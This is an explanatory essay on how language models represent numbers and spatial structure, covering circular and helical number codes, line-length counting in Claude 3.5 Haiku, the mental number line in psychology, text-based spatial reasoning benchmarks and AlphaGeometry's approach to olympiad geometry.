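In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small network had learned this method. They trained it to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Each number was an arbitrary token, so the network could learn how the numbers were related only from the sums. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

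At first the network memorised these sums and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. By then it was using the following method:

1. Turn each number a into the cosine and sine of 360° × ka/113, for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).
2. Combine the cosines and sines of the two numbers, using the formulas above, to get those of a + b.
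3. For every possible answer c, calculate cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/113) and add up the results for the five values of k.

For the right answer, all five cosines equal 1. A single value of k would barely distinguish it from the wrong answers, because one of them is always off by only 1/113 of a turn and has a cosine of 0.998. But different wrong answers come close for each k, so when the network adds all five cosines, the right answer has a clearly higher total.

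When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies improved it slightly. This is unusually complete evidence that a network calculates by rotation, but the network did only modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks learned qualitatively different methods for the same task when the training settings changed.

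### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for similar circles in language models trained only on ordinary text. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year, each in order around a circle. They then tested three such models on questions such as "Four months from January is".

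| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 had the circles but could hardly answer the questions, so having a circle isn't enough.

To test whether the two better models used their circles, Engels and colleagues replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and found that a point's angle determined which day the model treated as the starting day. They concluded that these circles were the basic units of the calculation.

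Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Arithmetic in the Wild* about Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of these models. They found that when the model is asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition and later converts 14 to February.

Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of an activation from one question into another. Copying from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a question about months with "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114. Copying from month questions to addition problems produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, and never produced a month. The copied activations also differed between 9 and 21, although both lead to September. On a circle of twelve months, 9 and 21 would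 be the same point, so the model can't have been using that circle at this stage.

The two sets of results are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed which day or month the model started from. This shows that the model gets its starting point from the circle, but not that it adds by turning the circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and questions that count forwards, so other models may still add by turning the circle.

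### Numbers on a helix

Llama's ordinary addition seems to use circles too, but with periods that suit decimal numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how three text-only models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and along a straight line that rises with the number. Combining a circle with the line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

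The table shows how turning the four circles would add 37 and 25.

| Circle repeats every | 37 | 25 | Sum of the angles | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | It is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It is 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | Its last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | It is 62 |

The last circle would be enough to give the answer if it were perfectly accurate, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could turn 62 into 61 or 63. On the circle that repeats every 2, neighbours are on opposite sides. Feucht and colleagues found two neurons in Llama that track whether the answer is odd or even, and switching them off made answers that were off by one more likely. 14 and 114 are at the same point on all four circles, which may be why the copied activations sometimes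 gave answers 100 too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's activation with the helix's approximation of the right number's activation. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the right number's complete activation. A general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. The circles without the straight line raised it by 6.83, so they account for most of the helix's effect.

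But the explanation is incomplete. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted wave formulas to the most influential 1% of GPT-J's neurons, the formulas gave about 75% of the performance of the neurons' real values. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the general-purpose summary worked better than the helix. The researchers also couldn't find the step where the model combines two numbers. They suspect the model uses the formulas for cos(a + b) and sin(a + b), but haven't shown this.

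Feucht and colleagues got closer to this step in Llama. They found 28 neurons in one layer that fall into groups, one for each period. The outputs of each group add up to an arrow pointing at the correct angle on that period's circle. Switching off all 28 neurons cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

### Shortcuts, and patterns that do nothing

Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons. Their account overlaps with Kantamneni and Tegmark's rival account more than it seems to. For example, one neuron in Llama responds only when both numbers are even, which is a rule of thumb for spotting even answers and also part of the circle that repeats every 2.

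Larger numbers need further methods. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research in which models had separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when they received a three-digit number as a single token. It also describes off-by-one errors in long additions, caused by noise in the carry signal.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly all the language models it examined represent numbers with waves of this kind. But a repeating pattern can also appear in something that can't use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns repeating every 2, 5 and 10 in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, probably because writers favour round numbers. They then trained several networks on the same text and used linear probes to read each number's last digit from its embedding. The probes did well on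 a transformer, the design behind most language models. They did no better than guessing on an LSTM, an older design, although its embeddings had an even stronger pattern repeating every 10.

Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. The transformer still developed the repeating patterns, but the probe failed. The pattern is useful only if it separates numbers with different last digits by more than it scatters numbers with the same last digit. Finding the pattern alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything about arithmetic.

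### Counting characters to the end of a line

Some text, such as old emails and court rulings, has a fixed line width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to count the characters so far, work out the width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their examples, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the current line has reached 42. "Tin" would fit, but "aluminum" would not, because it needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it.

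The model represents the possible counts, from 1 to 150, along a curve that twists through six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues call the curve a one-dimensional manifold because a single number, the count, locates any point on it. When they replaced the activation for one count with the activation for another, the model changed its prediction about whether the line would end.

An *attention head*, a part of the network that brings in information from earlier tokens, compares the current count with the line width. A circle shows why a curve helps here. The dot product of two points on it, at angles x and y, is

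cos x cos y + sin x sin y = cos(x − y)

The dot product of the count and the width is largest when their angles are equal. If the attention head first turns every count forwards by the equivalent of five characters, the dot product is largest when the line of text has five characters left. If the counts and widths lay along a straight line instead, the dot product would be the count multiplied by the width, which keeps growing as the text gets longer and has no peak near the end.

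The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the heads twist it similarly. Before the twist, the vectors for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, the vector for each width has a similarity of almost 1 with the vector for a slightly smaller count. One head gives similar results for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the model combines several heads with different twists to tell them apart. It then stores the space remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

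Claude 3.5 Haiku is multimodal, but *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a similar helix in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model. Removing the three directions that contained the helix greatly increased the model's errors in ending lines, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

Todd and colleagues also trained Llama to make its helix more regular, without correcting its answers. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. They did the same with the decimal circles that Llama uses for adding months, and its accuracy on a hard set of month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about as much as with ordinary training. But when they copied only the more regular shapes into the original model, the results barely changed. The average error was 12.9 characters, and the accuracy on month questions was 37.3%. The training must also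 have changed something else that the model needed.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A clock face is continuous, so the hand can stop between two numbers. If the circle of days works the same way, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should represent a time such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did.

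In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's representations of the seven days of the week and moved the model's activation along it. The model's answers shifted gradually from each day to the next. When they moved the activation in a straight line across the middle of the curve, the answers jumped between days that aren't neighbours. They concluded that the shape of the representation matters for the model's behaviour.

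Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, replied that Wurgaft and colleagues had changed a layer close to the output, where almost any gradual change produces a gradual change in the answer. When Gupta and colleagues made the same kind of change in the second layer, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next.

They also found the shift that Engels and colleagues had reported, but it was at most 6.3° for clock times, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large move in another direction changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a sentence left the day uncertain, the activation moved towards the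 centre of the circle instead of around it.

The model therefore seems to have seven separate states that lie in a circle, and the curve between them comes from the researchers' fitting. People also treat days of the week as separate, so this finding may not apply to quantities that vary smoothly.

### The mental number line

People also connect numbers with positions. In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found that people take longer to pick the larger of two digits when they are close together, such as 5 and 6, than when they are far apart, such as 2 and 9. One explanation is that people place numbers along a *mental number line*, where close numbers are harder to tell apart.

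In 1993 Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues asked people to press a left or right key to show whether a digit was odd or even. People responded faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right, although size had nothing to do with the task. Psychologists call this the *SNARC effect*, short for spatial-numerical association of response codes. The effect depends on the range of numbers tested. People judged 5 faster with the right hand when the digits ran from 0 to 5, but faster with the left when they ran from 4 to 9.

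The effect also varies with culture. Samuel Shaki and colleagues reported in 2009 that it ran from left to right in Canadians and from right to left in Palestinians, who read both words and numbers in that direction. Israelis, who read words from right to left but numbers from left to right, showed no reliable effect.

The SNARC effect doesn't prove that people have a permanent mental number line. In 2011 Jean-Philippe van Dijck and Wim Fias had people memorise short lists of numbers in mixed-up order. Which hand responded faster then depended on a number's place in the list, not its size. Other psychologists have suggested that people pair "small" with "left" and "large" with "right" as matching categories, which would produce the effect without a number line.

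Claude's character counter resembles the mental number line in one way. The parts of the model that respond to particular counts cover wider ranges as the counts get larger, and people also judge large quantities less precisely than small ones. The number helix is less similar, because 7, 17 and 97 are at the same point on the circle that repeats every 10, while 7 and 97 are far apart on a number line. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the helix to decimal digits, which people also use because they give more accurate results than judging lengths. The SNARC effect has no direct equivalent in a text-only model, because the model doesn't respond with a left or right hand.

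### Working geometry or a periodic code

These circles can be understood as a code for remainders. A number's positions on the circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 give its remainders after division by those numbers, and a short list of labels could hold the same information. The model stores the remainders as sines and cosines because they are easy to combine, and the circle appears only when a researcher plots the sine against the cosine.

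*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) supports this reading. It studies small networks trained on modular multiplication, which had seemed to use a much messier method than rotation. Putting the numbers in a different order made the method clear. With remainders after division by 7, for instance, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1 and then repeat. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, 2 × 6 is the fifth power, which is 5 (12 leaves a remainder of 5). The network can therefore multiply by adding positions around a circle. But 2 sits between 3 and 6 on that circle, so distances around it don't match differences in size.

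The other reading is that the geometry is real and the models calculate partly with it. The modular-addition network combines angles, and Claude's attention heads twist one curve to line it up with another. When researchers changed positions on these shapes, the answers changed as predicted, which the researchers' way of plotting the data can't explain.

For addition, the two readings describe the same calculation, because multiplying sines and cosines by the formulas above rotates a circle. They differ over whether closeness on the shape matters to the model's calculations. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that the positions between days of the week mean very little. For character counts, closeness does matter, because the heads use it to detect when the end of the line is near.

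The line-break curve is the best candidate here for a spatial representation because a character count, unlike a month or a number, gives a distance across the page when every character has the same width. The curve represents only one dimension, though, and a drawing or geometrical figure needs at least two.

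## Can language models imagine and transform shapes described in words?

In 1989 Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah gave people step-by-step instructions for building a shape in their heads. In one set, people imagined a capital D, turned it 90° to the left, and attached a capital J to the bottom centre. The result looks like an umbrella, with the curve of the D on top and the J as the handle. The instructions never mention umbrellas, and the shape is hard to guess before the last step. Psychologists have often argued that people can solve such problems only by forming a mental picture and inspecting it. Language models can take the same test, because the instructions and the answer are both in words.

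### Sixty shapes made from letters

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, extended the test to 60 sets of instructions: 12 adapted from the original experiment and 48 new ones, which are very unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data. In one of the new sets, two lowercase o's touch side by side, a third sits on top of them, and a v touches the bottom. The result could be balloons, a bunch of flowers or an ice cream.

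Each of 100 people listened to recordings of 15 sets and answered without drawing anything. Because several answers can be reasonable, another 376 people rated how well each answer described a picture of the intended shape, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). McCarty and Morales also rated every answer, and gave their ratings and the public's equal weight.

| Who answered | Average score |
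|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating an image at each step | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro did significantly better than people. McCarty and Morales say o3 did too, but its lead doesn't meet the stricter threshold they set because they were making many comparisons. The conditions favoured the models, because the best ones could write thousands of words of reasoning before answering, while people could replay the recordings but had to keep the shape in mind. People said "I don't know" 54 times, but the models never did, even on the hardest sets, so a confident answer from a model doesn't show that it has worked out the shape.

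GPT-5 scored much higher when it reasoned more. Its score rose from 2.04 with reasoning set to minimal to 2.53 on low, 2.97 on medium and 3.35 on high. The model and its training were the same each time, so the extra reasoning must account for the improvement. What GPT-5 had learned about letters and objects was not enough for it to recognize the umbrella immediately.

Generating pictures didn't help. When McCarty and Morales had o3 draw the shape at each step with OpenAI's image generator, its average fell from 3.13 to 2.77. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about the same with pictures as without. Image generators often put parts in the wrong place, and a mistake in one drawing carries over to the next, so accurate pictures might still help. There was a similar gap on *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), a benchmark that includes images. The best model answering in text, GPT-5.4, scored 61%, and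 the best one answering with generated images, GPT Image 2, scored 54%. People scored 88%. The text and image scores come from different models, so the gap between them may not be due to the form of the answer.

### Why the best scores don't show what text can teach

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations for the models' success. A model might reason with statements, using what people have written about the shapes of letters and objects. It might also reason with statements but draw on what it learned from images about how things look. Or it might form something like a picture. McCarty and Morales think this last explanation is unlikely because models are poor at generating pictures with several parts in the right places.

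The models that beat people are all multimodal, so their scores don't show whether training on text alone is enough. McCarty and Morales argue that these models relied only on language because the test included no pictures. Their argument holds only if training on images doesn't affect how a model handles words.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found that multimodal training does affect text-only reasoning. They averaged a multimodal model's activations for text and for images, and took the direction from one average to the other. They removed this direction from the model's activations while it answered text-only questions. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

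Without this direction, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on questions about another person's viewpoint fell from 59% to 27% on an easy set and from 69% to 26% on a hard one, where guessing would give 25%. It still gave complete answers, and removing random directions changed its accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The model was therefore using a direction that separates images from text, even though it was given no images.

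The information in this direction is not purely spatial. Removing it from the larger Qwen3-VL-32B also cut the model's accuracy at recalling the colours and materials of objects from 100% to 29%. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the information "vision-shaped" and don't claim that the models form pictures.

Training on images may also have strengthened something that text had already produced. Zhang and colleagues took a direction from the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL and removed it from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell 18.5 points more on the tasks they classed as spatial than on logical ones. Removing a direction taken from another multimodal model, Chameleon, made almost no difference in the text-only LLaMA-7B. This result is hard to interpret, because a direction that matters in one model may have no role in another.

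The letter test includes one comparison between related models. Qwen 3, which is text-only, averaged 1.58, and Qwen 3 VL, which also learned from images, averaged 1.99. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.109), but both models did so badly that the test was unlikely to reveal any advantage from images. No text-only model has matched people on this test, including DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b. This doesn't prove that text is insufficient, because these open models differ from the commercial ones in many ways besides their lack of images.

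### Directions that turn with the traveller

Other tests use rooms, routes and grids instead of letters. In 2023 Yutaro Yamada and colleagues gave models written directions around small grids and asked what they would find there. A benchmark called SPACE (unrelated to the English Lego programme), presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, includes written versions of psychologists' tests. Both tests are now mainly of historical interest, but some of the SPACE questions are still hard for mid-sized models. Zhang and colleagues gave them to Qwen3-VL-32B in 2026. It answered 43% of the mental rotation questions and 59% of the perspective-taking questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

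A common difficulty is keeping track of which way someone is facing. Suppose a traveller starts at (0, 0), facing up the page, and is told to go "right 2, then forward 1". If "forward" always means up the page, the traveller ends at (2, 1). If "forward" means the way the traveller is facing, and the traveller turned to go right, the traveller ends at (3, 0).

Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) tested both versions in *Grid Spatial Understanding*. In one task, models received a route as a list of coordinates and had to write the directions for it.

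| Model | Fixed directions | Directions that turn with the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (multimodal) | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o (multimodal) | 89% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (text-only) | 100% | 47% |
| Llama 70B (text-only) | 26% | 9% |

The models often worked out the new heading but then did not use it. In one answer, GPT-4o was facing the equivalent of west, turned right, and concluded that it was facing east, when the correct answer was north. On a fixed grid "right" means east, so the model seems to have reverted to that more common convention.

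Text-only models can learn to avoid this mistake. Sidhu and Hockenmaier trained FlanT5, a text-only model with fewer than a billion parameters, on 3,000 examples of the task, and it then scored 95% with directions that turn. This shows that a small network can learn the rule from purpose-made examples, but not that it would learn it from ordinary writing. Training on images did not reliably help. Pixtral did better with fixed directions than its text-only relative, Mistral, but the image-trained versions of Qwen at 7 and 32 billion parameters did worse than the text-only ones.

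Gemini 3 Pro had more trouble when Sidhu and Hockenmaier combined several tasks. It had to follow a route, work out its final heading, pick out two structures from a single list of coloured blocks, and describe where one was relative to the other. It scored 0.62 out of 1. It sometimes confused similar shapes or mixed up "in front of" and "behind".

### Whose left?

*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) used people's written descriptions of real rooms. Some gave positions by compass direction, and others relative to an observer or an object, such as "to the left of the bed". DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 89% of questions about where objects were when the description used compass directions, but only 43% when it gave positions relative to an observer or object. Only 28 questions were of the second kind, so the 43% is a rough estimate, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

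Jiang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that models can't change perspective. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86% of the 117 questions they classed as perspective changes right, and none of those questions came with a viewer-centred description. Some smaller models did fail at these questions, including Qwen2.5-7B, which got 34% right. DeepSeek's difficulty may lie in interpreting the description. "To the left of the bed" can mean the left of someone lying in it or of someone looking at it from the door, and a model that picks the wrong meaning will get the answer wrong even if the rest of its reasoning is correct.

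*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on descriptions of simulated homes in eight languages. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89% of the questions on simple facts, but only about a quarter of those on viewpoints and directions. Every model that could answer the questions on simple facts had a similar drop.

Pan and colleagues also gave some of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who couldn't take notes. These speakers scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages, and about 41% on questions about how a scene changes. The zero may exaggerate the difficulty of the viewpoint questions, because people skipped some, which counted as wrong. Since these people could certainly picture a room, a low score on such questions doesn't show that a model lacks a spatial ability that people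 have. Pan and colleagues suggest that models and people both run out of verbal working memory. The scores are consistent with that, but models and people could also be failing for different reasons.

### Answers that come from familiar phrases

A model can also go wrong by repeating a common association. Jiang and colleagues described a person lying on their back with their head to the north, and asked about left and right. The person's left hand points east, but models often answered west. West is correct for someone standing and facing north, and "left" and "west" appear together in text far more often than "left" and "east". The models also tended to assume that a bed faces north, whatever the description said.

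A model can also answer correctly because the phrasing is familiar. In one set of Pan and colleagues' viewpoint questions, the model only has to judge whether a statement about a rotation is consistent. Qwen2.5-7B got 90% of these right in English, but only 0% to 3% in most other languages. The geometry is the same in every language, so the model was probably relying on the English wording.

This is why McCarty and Morales's new letter shapes are useful. One of them makes a computer mouse from an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D, a combination probably nobody had written about before. The best models can't have solved the new sets by remembering published answers, although they could still have used common associations, such as that a dome with a hook below it is an umbrella.

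### Losing track of a changing layout

Some problems need many steps, and a mistake at any point can make the result wrong. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such problems using grids of about 250 cells in two, three or four dimensions. A model receives the starting grid, the rules and a list of events, all as text. The events might slide an object until it hits an obstacle, reflect part of the grid or grow a coloured region by one layer. The model must then give the final value of every cell without using tools.

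GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the six models tested, got the whole grid right 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64. A small, constant error rate could produce this drop. If a model handled each event correctly 97% of the time, and any mistake ruined the final grid, it would get the grid right after 64 events about 14% of the time (0.97⁶⁴). This calculation is simplified, since a later event can erase a mistake or spread it.

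The wrong answers also suggest that the model loses track of the grid gradually. After 16 events, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's incorrect grids differed from the right one in five cells or fewer, but after 64 events few did. On the longer sequences, the model got 79 of 96 grids right when the events recoloured whole connected regions, but only 17 of 96 when they grew or wore away a region's edge. To find an edge, a model has to check the neighbours of many cells, and it can make a mistake at each check.

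GPT-5.6 Sol is multimodal, and developers have released stronger models since. Its results show that a model that has learned the rules and can apply them well once may still lose track of the layout.

### Does the notation matter?

A model may also make errors because it receives a drawn grid as one long sequence. This could make it hard to tell which cells are above which, especially when a single token covers several cells.

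This can't explain the decline in Grid-Bench. Xu and colleagues listed the coordinates and value of each non-empty cell instead of drawing the grid, and all six models could reproduce the starting grid almost perfectly when there were no changes to apply. The models could read and write the notation, so the errors came from applying the changes.

Grids can even help models reason about positions described in words. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) uses StepGame, a set of problems in which a model reads a chain of statements such as "A is left of B" and "B is above C" and must work out how two distant items are related. Accuracy on long chains fell sharply when models reasoned in ordinary sentences. Converting the statements into a grid first gave the best results overall and improved the accuracy of small models by up to 25%.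 As in Larkin and Simon's pulley problem, the two forms contain the same facts, but with a grid, the model doesn't have to combine the whole chain again for every question. GPT-5.1 was already good at reasoning in sentences, so it had less to gain.

Ordinary language adds to the difficulty. On Pan and colleagues' questions about changing scenes, GPT-4o scored 62% with scenes described in a structured notation, 52% in English and 30% in Arabic. The rooms and events were the same, so much of the gap between English and Arabic must come from reading the language rather than reasoning about space.

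### More reasoning doesn't always help

GPT-5's results on the letter test suggest that some failures happen because the model answers too soon. Pan and colleagues compared prompts that asked for an immediate answer with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. On viewpoint questions, asking for reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10% to 43%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 points.

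Some of the harm on other tasks came from formatting errors rather than spatial reasoning. When the models had to describe a scene in JSON, a strict data format, many mixed their reasoning into the answer and broke the format. The share of Mistral 7B's answers in valid JSON fell from 70% to 7%. Also, asking a model to write out its steps doesn't train it to use them well. A weak model may write the wrong heading in its second step and base later steps on it.

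### Coordinates in place of a picture

Written reasoning could solve the umbrella problem without any image. The D's straight stroke could run from (−1, −2) to (−1, 2), with its curve bulging out to (1, 0). A quarter turn to the left then moves each point (x, y) to (−y, x).

| Part | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| One end of the stroke | (−1, −2) | (2, −1) |
| Other end of the stroke | (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) |
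| Furthest point of the curve | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Both ends of the stroke are now at height −1, and the curve rises above them to a height of 1, so the D has become a dome with a flat base. The middle of the base is (0, −1), so the J starts there, runs down to (0, −4) and hooks to the left. A model could describe the result as a dome with a rod below it that ends in a hook. Recognizing an umbrella from that description requires knowledge of objects, but not a picture of the shape.

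Each line of the reasoning stores a result that the next line uses, much as a person might keep the intermediate shapes in mind. The model therefore doesn't have to hold the whole figure in its activations, which would explain why GPT-5 did worse with less reasoning. The same approach works for many geometry problems. It also resembles the analytic strategies that some people with aphantasia report. In McCarty and Morales's study, the one participant who reported no mental imagery had the fifth-highest score of the 100.

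McCarty and Morales didn't examine the models' internal states, so their results don't show that GPT-5 used coordinates. It could have tracked the shape with phrases such as "flat side down", or kept some of the layout in its activations. Even if it wrote out coordinates, its activations might also contain a spatial representation of the points.

### Telling written calculation from a spatial state

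A researcher could test this by altering the model's written reasoning. After the model has turned the D, the researcher could change the top of the curve from (0, 1) to (0, −3) and let the model continue. The curve would then hang below the flat side, like a bowl. If the model relies on what it has written, its answer should change to fit the new shape. If it has a separate record of the shape, it might detect the mistake or still answer "umbrella". A changed answer would be less informative, because a model with an internal layout might also update that layout when it reads the altered number.

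Hiding the text is a stricter control. *The Missing Root* (Magnan and Kozlowski, 2026) adds a separate store to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The store holds numbers for each object's position, orientation, size and outline. The model reads a description, places the objects in the store and moves them as instructed. A mask then blocks all the earlier text, so the model must answer using only the question and the store.

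Magnan and Kozlowski tried this on 200 problems that described layouts only in relative terms, such as one object being to the left of another. The model answered every yes-or-no question correctly. When they replaced the contents of the store with zeros or random values, the model's accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. So the answers must have come from the stored layout, not from remembered sentences. But Magnan and Kozlowski built the store and trained the model to use it with exact positions and outlines, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary language model has anything similar.

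To test an ordinary model, researchers would have to ask for an answer without written reasoning and edit the model's activations, as others did with the Othello and taxi networks. If the model represents the turned D spatially, a single edit that turns the D further should change the answers to several questions, including which side is flat, where the curve peaks and what the finished shape looks like. An edit that changed only the word "umbrella" would be much weaker evidence of a spatial representation.

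The length of a model's reasoning could give another clue to how it rotates shapes. People take longer to compare two shapes when the angle between them is larger. A model that applies a rotation formula should need about as many tokens for a turn of 170° as for one of 10°, but more for every extra point it has to track. If a model's reasoning grew with the angle for a fixed number of points, it would probably be turning the shape in small steps. As with people's response times, though, this would not settle what format the representation has.

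## How AI systems solve geometry problems

Coordinates can replace a picture only if the solver knows what to look for in them. Lemmata's 2025 essay *Shapes vs. Words* illustrates this with a puzzle about magnetic toy tiles that language models of the time usually got wrong. Since then, AI systems have solved olympiad geometry problems and proved research conjectures about waves and shapes. Their written solutions give some clues to how they did it.

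### Half a pyramid

The puzzle concerns a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces. Two of its faces are equilateral triangles with sides of length 1, and the other two are right-angled triangles whose shorter sides have length 1. What shape do two of these solids make when glued together along a right-angled face?

The essay describes building a shape from four tiles and not recognizing it from either of two angles. Clicking it together with a second one showed that the two made a square pyramid.

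We can confirm this with coordinates. One tetrahedron can have its corners at O = (0, 0, 0), B = (1, 0, 0), C = (1, 1, 0) and P = (½, ½, √2/2). The edge OC has length √2 and the other five have length 1, so the faces OBP and BCP are equilateral, and OBC and OCP are right-angled. The second tetrahedron is glued along OCP, which lies in the vertical plane x = y. It is therefore the mirror image of the first in that plane, and its remaining corner is D = (0, 1, 0).

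Two tetrahedra have eight faces in total, and gluing them together hides two, which normally leaves six. Here, OBC and OCD both lie at height zero and meet the glued face at right angles, which add up to a straight angle, so the two faces merge into a square. The equilateral faces on either side of the join meet at about 109.5°, so they stay separate. The resulting solid has five faces, a square and four equilateral triangles.

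Three models each attempted the puzzle four times. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini-high never solved it, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it once. Ten of the eleven wrong answers described a solid with six faces.

In one wrong answer, Gemini calculated correct coordinates but didn't notice that four of the corners lay in the plane x + y = 1. This happens, for example, if the top of the pyramid is at (0, 0, 0) and the corners of its base are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (½, ½, √2/2) and (½, ½, −√2/2). The pyramid then lies on its side, so a solver has to add x and y to find the base. Gemini's one correct answer included a check for merged faces. When asked how many faces the shape had, Gemini was right three times out of four.

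The coordinates contained the answer, but the model had to come up with the test that would reveal it, whereas a person holding the tiles could see that two of them line up. The scores come from a handful of attempts in 2025 and are out of date, because developers have since replaced the models with much stronger ones. All three models were also multimodal, so their scores are weak evidence about what a model can learn from text alone.

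### A language model that suggests points

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which appeared in 2024, combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives facts by fixed rules. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, explains that the engine can't introduce new objects into a figure, although many proofs need them. The language model supplies these. The system works in a loop:

1. The engine derives everything it can from the assumptions.
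2. If the conclusion isn't among the results, the language model proposes a new point.
3. The engine derives what follows from the enlarged figure, and the loop repeats until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of time.

Suppose a triangle has a right angle at C, and M is the midpoint of its longest side, AB. The goal is to prove that M is equally far from A and C. Suppose the language model proposes adding N, the midpoint of AC. The line joining the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side, so MN is parallel to BC and therefore perpendicular to AC. Since MN also cuts AC in half, every point on it, including M, is equally far from A and C. N is not in the problem statement, but once it is added to the figure, each step follows by rule.

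The language model can be trained without human proofs. A program draws random figures, and the engine derives facts about them and records which points each proof used. If a figure contained M and N, for example, the engine could derive that MA equals MC. The proof uses N even though the fact can be stated without it, so the program has an example of a useful extra point. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) reports that AlphaGeometry learned from about 100 million synthetic examples and solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students.

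*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) describes an improved version of AlphaGeometry. The new system solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%, and its formal language could express 88% of them, up from 66%. It also ran several searches at once and shared results among them.

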